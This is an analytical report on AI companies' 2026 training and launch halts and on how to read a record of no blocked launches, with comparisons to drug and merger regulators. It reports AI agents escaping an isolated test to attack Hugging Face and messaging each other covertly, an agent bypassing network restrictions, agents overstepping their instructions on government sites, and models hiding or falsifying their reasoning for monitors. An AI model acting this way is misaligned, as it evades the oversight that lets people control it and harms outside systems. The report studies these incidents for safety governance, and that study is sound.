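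The embedded evaluators would also address the shortage of information that weakens OpenAI's board committee. Both companies have voluntarily started to embed them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. For now they can report a problem, but OpenAI decides whether to launch.

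Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a government veto would help only if it relied on stricter tests than the companies now set for themselves.

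## When have safety concerns halted training or withheld a model?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted work on unreleased models over safety concerns. These halts are the strongest evidence that the companies don't always find a way to go ahead. Most happened during training, testing or internal use, before anyone had to decide whether to launch. OpenAI gave up training one model altogether.

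### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it called "highly isolated" when the models escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026) investigated and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked out how to exchange messages. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

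OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but according to Transformer, a news site about AI, doing so was a good way to achieve the goal they had been given. A launch review couldn't have prevented the attack, because it happened during the kind of testing that such a review depends on.

Right after the attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Also in July, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model while it built new safeguards. Mowshowitz praised the company for doing this and for describing the problem in detail, but complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and react only when the misalignment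 interferes with a planned deployment.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed two larger measures. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring. It was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs and tests provided more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

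The two-week pause gave engineers time to secure the training environment, work that can be done on a schedule. The hold on the largest run depends on evidence about the models themselves, and it could last indefinitely if that evidence doesn't come. OpenAI gave no date for ending it.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). So an incident and a review both contributed. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though Astra still launched 16 days after the announcement.

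### A second pause in September

The improved safeguards failed within about a month. On September 20, an agent in a web-search training exercise got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the training task after two and a half hours. OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones.

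The monitoring worked much better than in July, when staff saw suspicious activity but advised against stopping the test. But two and a half hours is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allows for top-priority alerts, though it is unclear whether this alert had that priority.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25 and then paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, links the pause to the escape and notes that the upgrades after Hugging Face had proved insufficient. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, points to another disclosure, made hours before the pause, that OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions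 on federal websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Both disclosures probably contributed to the pause.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. On October 23 it announced that it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. According to OpenAI, the pause lasted 11 days, and the company decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

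The abandoned model is the closest case to a cancelled launch in the public record, but OpenAI had not announced a release and could train a similar model in a more secure environment. OpenAI lost one set of weights and the computing time spent on them, a much smaller loss than giving up a product.

### Anthropic's pause over the summer

In August, Anthropic suggested that it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevent the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Axios also observed that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

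Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had halted higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents it reported in July. Anthropic had also paused outside cyber evaluations of those models and, briefly, its own tests. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

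The pause followed the July incidents and lasted several weeks, so at least part of it probably happened before Anthropic made its claim in August. Training halts can also be less visible than postponed launches, which customers notice. People outside Anthropic might not have known about this pause if the company hadn't described it.

### What Anthropic held back in November

On November 30, Dario Amodei published an essay that described three separate measures, each affecting a different stage of a model's life.

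Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models and wanted to improve them first.

In the second case, Anthropic delayed full internal use of a frontier model that Amodei didn't name. Staff could use it only in limited ways while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

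In the third case, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough.

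Many news reports conflated these measures. Johnson described the six weeks as a delay to the public release of the latest model, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the pretraining delay as a pause in release. The six weeks and the January check apply to pretraining. Even without the delay, a model that began pretraining in November would not have reached customers for some time, so the delay does not affect what they can use now.

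The release pause seems at odds with Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public that same month. Amodei didn't say when the pause began, so Anthropic may have launched Fable 5.2 first and then held back stronger models, or Fable 5.2 may have been one of the postponed launches, released once the classifiers were ready. The first is more likely, because Amodei was writing about the standard that "more capable models require", and Eadicicco, reporting on the day of the essay, described the pause as still in force. If so, the pause is a delay rather than an indefinite hold, since Anthropic is working on the classifiers and speaks of launches it has pushed back, though it has given no date.

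Amodei also announced that after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company regards this as an experiment. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

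The length of these measures doesn't show which matters most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a forecasting model. The six-week pretraining delay would set back dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later.

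The pretraining delay has such a small effect because staff can still develop better methods in the meantime, using existing models to help. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up. Five successive waits of 14 days would cause a total delay of 70 days if all research stopped during each one, but the actual delay is much shorter.

These estimates are uncertain, and they measure something different from what Amodei meant when he called six weeks "very substantial." He was talking about a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can reduce Anthropic's lead while doing little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

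Investors didn't seem worried about the cost. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although rumours of an encryption breakthrough had also circulated that weekend. The staffing changes are stronger evidence that the company gave something up. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

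The company was also under pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its actions in ways that are hard to see. Outsiders can't yet tell which explains the November measures.

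### Employees who doubt that some models can be released

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen of them familiar with the debates, said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors.

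The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were solvable. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, perhaps selling products built on them but not the models themselves. Still others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the companies' staff, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. It does show that refusing a release, or even ending training, has become a serious proposal inside both companies.

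Responding to the concern, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and mentioned a delay to pretraining.

Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe it could not, he writes, "we would stop". Anthropic's own leaders would decide whether that condition had been met, and some of their employees may already think it has.

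### What the halts have in common

Leaving aside Astra's own pause in August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nine halts in these five months.

| What the company halted | Stage | What prompted it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: one model's internal deployment | Internal use | Misaligned behaviour | When new safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, July: code and internet tools in research clusters | Research and testing | Hugging Face attack | Case by case, after checks |
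| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Training | Hugging Face attack and early findings about Astra | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training | The same | After more evidence of alignment; no date |
| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk training and cyber tests | Training and testing | Incidents disclosed in July | Mostly over by September 1 |
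| OpenAI, September: training, evaluation and tool use | Training and internal use | New escape; incidents on government websites | Ended after 11 days, except for one model |
| Anthropic, by November: general release of new frontier models | Launch | Classifiers below the company's standard | When the classifiers improve; no date |
| Anthropic, by November: full internal use of one model | Internal use | Need for more testing and stronger controls | Not stated |
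| Anthropic, November: pretraining of the next model | Before training | No incident; a wish for better security and alignment | January at the earliest |

The companies announced all nine as their own decisions. No regulator, board committee or outside tester is publicly known to have ordered any of them. The nine cases therefore show that executives will sometimes stop valuable work, but not that a safety team could have forced them to.

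At least five of the nine halts followed a problem in testing or use, so incidents explain more of them than formal reviews do. The release pause is the clearest case of a review leading to a refusal, because Anthropic held back launches after finding that its classifiers fell short of a standard. The pretraining delay was a precaution and, unlike most of the others, came before the model existed.

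Nearly all the halts have a condition for ending, but the company that wants to resume work decides when it has met that condition. OpenAI's experience shows the weakness of this arrangement. It resumed training in August after strengthening its safeguards, but an agent got past them in September. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", which may help them check such judgments, but they can't order a halt to continue.

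Eight of the nine halts happened before launch, which suggests that refusals are moving from launch to training and internal use. Such a shift makes sense, because if a model can break into another company's systems during a test, waiting until launch to stop it is too late. OpenAI likewise said in its August statement that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

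But the companies still delay launches as well as halting training. Anthropic recently paused a release, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Some of the apparent shift may come from greater openness, since Anthropic didn't disclose its summer pause until OpenAI had described one. Earlier training halts could have gone unreported. Judging by the record, refusals have spread to earlier stages, where they have mostly been short and conditional, like the launch delays.

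### Does withholding a model widen the gap?

If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it, only the company has access to its abilities. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 piece by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that such delays may do more harm than good.

The argument concerns a company that uses a model internally to do AI research and build a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful goals, it may pass them on. By the time the company reviews the successor for public release, the successor may be able to hide the problem or influence the decision. A review before launch therefore comes too late to prevent the dangerous step, which was letting the first model do the research.

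The group also thinks a large gap is bad in itself. It leaves the public and most of the government with less idea of what AI can do and less time to respond, and it gives a few people at one company abilities nobody else has. Outside researchers can't study the model or use it for safety work. Giving it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, loses most of the benefits of a public release. The group tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay public deployment unless they also slow down development and internal use. Ideally, a model that could automate AI research would reach the public before the company used it that way.

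The main reply is that public release creates risks that internal use doesn't. Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and very few of its employees are likely to be criminals or terrorists. The group accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term, but it is less sure about later years. It thought the risk from models like Mythos was still quite low.

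Public release can also speed up the race. Competitors can use a released model for their own research, or train their models on its answers. The group calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of releasing a model, but currently guesses that the benefits are greater. It also concedes that delaying a launch might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

Anthropic's November measures partly address the objection, because the company limited internal use of one model and postponed pretraining another while it was holding back public releases. These measures may not keep the gap from growing, because the release pause has no end date and the waiting period lasts only 14 days. After that, Anthropic's policy would let a new, still unreleased model help build its successor.

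## What does a low rate of blocked launches prove?

None of the eleven frontier launches by OpenAI and Anthropic in the year to early December 2026 ended in a refusal. That number alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were satisfied with the safeguards or had no power to refuse, and the remaining risk could be very different in those two cases.

### Two reviewers with the same record

In an invented example, a launch is worth 100 to the company. Releasing the model as planned would cause an expected harm of 80 to other people, in the same units. Light safeguards reduce the launch's value to 95 and the expected harm to 40. Heavy safeguards reduce the expected harm to 10, but they also reduce the value to 70 because they turn away customers and slow the product down.

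At one company, the reviewer has a veto and accepts harm of at most 15. Only the heavy safeguards meet that limit, so the company adds them and keeps 70, which is better than not launching.

At a second company with the same model, the reviewer can only advise. The executives decide, and they treat a fifth of the harm as a cost to the company, since some of it will lead to lawsuits or lost customers.

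| Option | Worth to the company | Expected harm | Worth minus a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | 100 | 80 | 84 |
| Light safeguards | 95 | 40 | 87 |
| Heavy safeguards | 70 | 10 | 68 |

These executives choose the light safeguards. Both companies have added protections, so both launches count as reshaped, but the second launch leaves four times as much harm as the first.

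The second result is also weak evidence about how much the executives care. They would choose the light safeguards if they counted anything between an eighth and five-sixths of the harm as their own loss. Below an eighth, they would release the model as planned, and above five-sixths, they would choose the heavy safeguards without anyone forcing them.

Now suppose the heavy safeguards leave harm of 20 instead of 10. The reviewer with the veto blocks the launch, while the executives at the second company choose the light safeguards as before. The count of blocked launches separates the two companies only in cases like this, where no safeguard brings the harm down to 15. (The executives would cancel a launch themselves only if the harm ran to several hundred, so that even a fifth of it exceeded what the launch was worth.)

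Blocking isn't necessarily the better result here, because a powerful reviewer can still apply a badly chosen limit. With heavy safeguards, the launch would have brought the company a benefit of 70 and caused harm of 20, so anyone who weighs the two equally would say the veto gave up a net gain of 50.

### Too few launches

Suppose launches that no safeguard can fix are rare, and reviewers with a veto block 5% of launches. Where reviewers can only advise, companies block 1%, because executives sometimes agree with the advice. If launches are independent, the probability of no blocks in 20 launches is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, when reviewers have a veto, and 0.99^20, or about 0.82, when they can only advise.

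Twenty reviews without a block therefore favour "weak" by only 2.3 to 1. Someone who began undecided should end up about 70% confident that the reviewers are weak. A single block among the 20 would instead have favoured "strong" by 2.3 to 1.

On the same assumptions, the eleven actual launches favour "weak" by about 1.6 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 73 launches in a row without a block, or more than six years at the current pace. Even 1.6 to 1 is probably too high, because the launches weren't independent. Anthropic's three pairs of Fable and Mythos models used much the same arrangement, so they are closer to one repeated decision than to three separate ones.

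The assumed block rates matter more than the number of launches. If strong reviewers would block 20% of launches, 20 launches without a block favour weak reviewers over strong ones by about 71 to 1. If strong reviewers would block only 2%, the ratio is 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Interpreting a record with no blocks therefore requires a rough estimate of how often reviewers refuse launches when they clearly have the power to.

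### Why strong reviewers may have little to refuse

People who expect a refusal try to avoid it. In the invented example, a company that knows about the limit of 15 will build the heavy safeguards before it submits the model. The reviewer then has nothing to add, and the launch is recorded as a release on the planned terms. If developers could predict a strong reviewer's decisions perfectly, the reviewer would never refuse anything. Refusals happen when a developer misjudges the standard or takes a chance on meeting it.

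This anticipation is easy to see in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and companies consult the agency long before they apply. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's drug centre received more than 4,500 meeting requests and about 12,300 study plans, known as protocols, in 2025. Lawyers do similar work before foreign takeovers. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*, a law firm's guide to American investment screening, suggests that buyers work out early whether a deal would still be worth doing under the conditions officials are likely to demand.

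Anthropic's early work on protections for Claude Opus 4 also looks like anticipation, though a developer might also prepare early because it or its customers care about the risk.

Selection reduces refusals in a different way, because developers drop doubtful projects before anyone reviews them. The usual estimate is that about 10% of drugs entering clinical trials eventually win approval. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, criticise the methods behind that figure, but most candidates would fail even if the true rate were twice as high. Most applications that reach the FDA succeed, so most failures must happen earlier. One would expect a high final approval rate after so many candidates have been dropped.

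OpenAI weeded out a model this way in the autumn, when it stopped training the one involved in September's escape, so no launch review ever had to consider it. Selecting which models go to review can also hide weakness. If executives expect an awkward finding, they can keep a model for their own staff and never ask for permission to release it. The launch record then shows no blocked launch, even though staff use the model every day.

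Anticipation and selection both push the refusal rate of a strong reviewer towards zero, which is where a powerless reviewer's rate starts.

### How often reviewers with real power refuse

Drug regulators refuse a large share of applications, at least at first. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives preliminary first-time approval rates for fiscal year 2024 applications of 76% for priority applications, which get a faster review, and 68% for standard ones. Over ten years of filings, the standard rate ranged from 50% to 68%.

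Most of these refusals aren't final. The FDA explains what is wrong in a "complete response" letter, and the company can apply again with more evidence. In 2025, the agency sent 19 such letters about 18 novel drugs and approved 46 novel drugs, seven of which had needed more than one attempt. On the scale for AI launches, those seven would count as delays. The FDA can also approve a drug and require the company to do further studies once the drug is on sale.

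Research ethics committees refuse much less often. In Britain, volunteers on these committees judge whether a proposed health study treats its participants properly. The Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026) counts 3,990 studies that received a final opinion in 2025. According to the Authority's *New report shows levels of public involvement in health and social care* (2026), 3,801 of those opinions were favourable, so about 5% were not. For trials of medicines alone, the Authority's *Performance report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 4% for 2025–26 and describes it as consistent with earlier experience.

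Counting only formal prohibitions can understate how many deals a review stops, as foreign-investment screening shows. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks, and the president can prohibit a deal. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* covers 207 notices from 2025, and the president prohibited only two of those deals. But in seven other cases, the buyers abandoned the deal after the committee either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions the buyers wouldn't accept. Including those seven raises the share of stopped deals from 1% to 4%.

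CFIUS cleared another 15 notices after the parties signed security agreements. Some of its conditions, such as allowing only authorised people to use a technology or keeping computer networks separate, would be familiar to an AI safety team. In most of the remaining complicated cases, the parties withdrew their notices and filed again, often to gain time to consider such terms. Over the ten years to 2025, presidents issued only nine decisions on 2,263 notices.

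Britain's system stops even fewer deals. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports 1,324 notifications and one prohibition in 2025–26. Officials called in 60 deals for closer review, and White & Case's *UK FDI* reports eight that they allowed with conditions. The year before, officials imposed conditions on 16 deals and ordered one buyer to unwind its purchase, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-25*.

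Merger control shows most clearly that a regulator can go a year without blocking anything and still have the power to block. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) records 325 merger decisions in 2025 and no prohibitions. No company withdrew a merger during an in-depth investigation either. A year earlier, 20% of significant EU merger investigations had ended with a blocked or abandoned deal, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*, which calls that figure exceptional. Only a handful of mergers face a significant investigation each year, so the rate varies widely.

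Companies in the United States reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025. The National Law Review counts 41 in which the authorities opened an in-depth investigation by demanding more information. The FTC, which shares merger review with the Justice Department, reports 18 enforcement actions.

| Review | Approved | Approved with conditions | Refused or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, filed in fiscal 2024 | 76% of priority and 68% of standard applications, first time | Included in approvals | The rest, though companies can reapply |
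| UK research ethics, 2025 | 95% of 3,990 studies | Included in approvals | About 5% |
| US foreign investment, 2025 | About 60% of 207 notices | 15 (7%) | 2 prohibited and 7 abandoned over security (4%) |
| UK foreign investment, 2025–26 | 98.9% of deals, without intervention | 8 | 1 |
| EU mergers, 2025 | 97% of 325 decisions | 9 (3%) | None |
| US mergers, fiscal 2025 | About 99% of 2,006 deals, without enforcement action | Counted with refusals | 18 enforcement actions (1%) |

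Most takeovers and mergers are routine, whereas every frontier model is near the limit of what its developer has handled before, so a fairer comparison uses only the deals that officials examined closely. British officials prohibited one of the 60 deals they called in, or about 2%. In the United States, CFIUS investigated 114 notices, and the nine stopped deals equal about 8% of that number. For significant EU mergers, the share stopped was 20% in one year and zero in the next.

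If strong AI reviewers refused 8% of launches, they would still have a 40% chance of refusing none of eleven. If they refused 20%, the chance would be 9%, which is a reason for suspicion but not strong evidence. So the absence of refusals is well within the range of what some powerful authorities produce.

Drug approval is the comparison least favourable to the AI companies, and arguably the closest, because it also involves testing a new product for danger before people can use it. If each launch had a 30% chance of failing at the first attempt, the probability of eleven successes in a row would be 0.02. But a drug that is refused at first and later approved has been delayed, and two of the eleven launches (18%) also had a disclosed delay. The comparable figure for the FDA's latest applications is 24% to 32%. The gap is modest, though the US government was responsible for most of one of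 the two delays.

### Where the comparison fails

All these authorities are independent of the applicant, and their refusals have legal force. A merger that falls under the EU's rules can't go ahead until the Commission clears it, and Global Legal Post's *European Union* (2026) notes that the Commission acts independently. CFIUS can review deals even after they close. Dechert points out that in both of the 2025 prohibitions, the president ordered the buyer to sell.

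Safety reviewers at AI companies mostly lack both protections. The comparison with merger and investment authorities shows that a low refusal rate doesn't prove these reviewers are weak. But it isn't evidence that they are strong, because those authorities were known to have power regardless of how often they refused.

Independence is a matter of degree. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency commits to deadlines in return, so it has reasons to keep applications moving. But a drug company that gets a refusal can't reorganise the FDA's review team or fire its members.

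An AI company can also change the standard. In the invented example, raising the limit from 15 to 40 would let the light safeguards pass, even if the reviewer kept a full veto and used it honestly. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the standard first applied to a model. A drug company can lobby for easier rules, but it can't rewrite them itself shortly before applying for approval.

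The burden of proof also differs between fields. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, whereas a merger normally goes ahead unless the authority finds a problem. This probably explains part of the large difference in refusal rates. As written, AI companies' policies resemble drug law, except that the developer judges its own evidence.

Official bodies also count withdrawals. The European Commission reports that companies withdrew 257 of the 9,647 mergers they notified between September 1990 and May 2025, including 56 during in-depth investigations. Not every withdrawal is a hidden refusal, but outsiders know how many there were. No AI company publishes equivalent figures showing how many models entered review, how many came back with conditions, and how many the company then dropped. Publishing those totals wouldn't require naming the models or revealing details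 useful to an attacker.

### Better evidence

Spending on safeguards distinguishes the two invented companies, since one spends 30 to protect its launch and the other spends 5. For real launches, the burden of safeguards includes lost sales, extra computing, months of delay and honest users who can't get an answer. A classifier that wrongly refuses one question in two thousand adds little to that burden. Blocking almost every biology question, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, adds much more because it turns away an entire profession. The baseline for comparison is what the company would have done without a review, so it helps to know what the product team first proposed.

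Expensive safeguards don't prove that reviewers have power over executives, though. Executives will choose heavy safeguards without any pressure if they treat nearly all the potential harm as their own loss, or if they think caution attracts customers. To find out who has the power, one has to look at launches where the executives objected to the safeguards.

Suppose that when executives object to a safeguard, strong reviewers get their way 60% of the time and weak ones 20%. One documented case in which the reviewers prevailed would then favour the view that they are strong by 3 to 1, which outweighs the evidence from 20 launches without a block. The OpenAI board committee's two formal requests for a delay don't count here, because they met no pushback. Useful records would include the reviewers' written recommendation, its date, the executives' reply and any change to the recommendation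 before that reply. The date matters because a reviewer who expects to lose may soften the advice before writing it down.

Neither cost nor conflict shows whether the public ended up safe enough, because an expensive safeguard may work badly and a reviewer can win an argument about the wrong risk. The remaining risk was 10 at one hypothetical company and 40 at the other, and that difference matters most to people outside the companies. Company ratings such as "very low but not negligible" are too vague to compare this way. Better measures would be the time a skilled attacker needs to break the safeguards, how often the model oversteps in ordinary use, and the harm people report after launch. Someone other than the developer should collect them, using the same methods for each company.

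The two invented reviewers' records would differ only for models that no available safeguard makes acceptable, and evidence from such models is the rarest. Anthropic's release pause in November comes close to such a case, but its own executives chose to wait. A case would be informative if the reviewers found every safeguard insufficient and the executives still wanted to launch. If the company then released the model, the reviewers' approval of its earlier launches would be worth much less.
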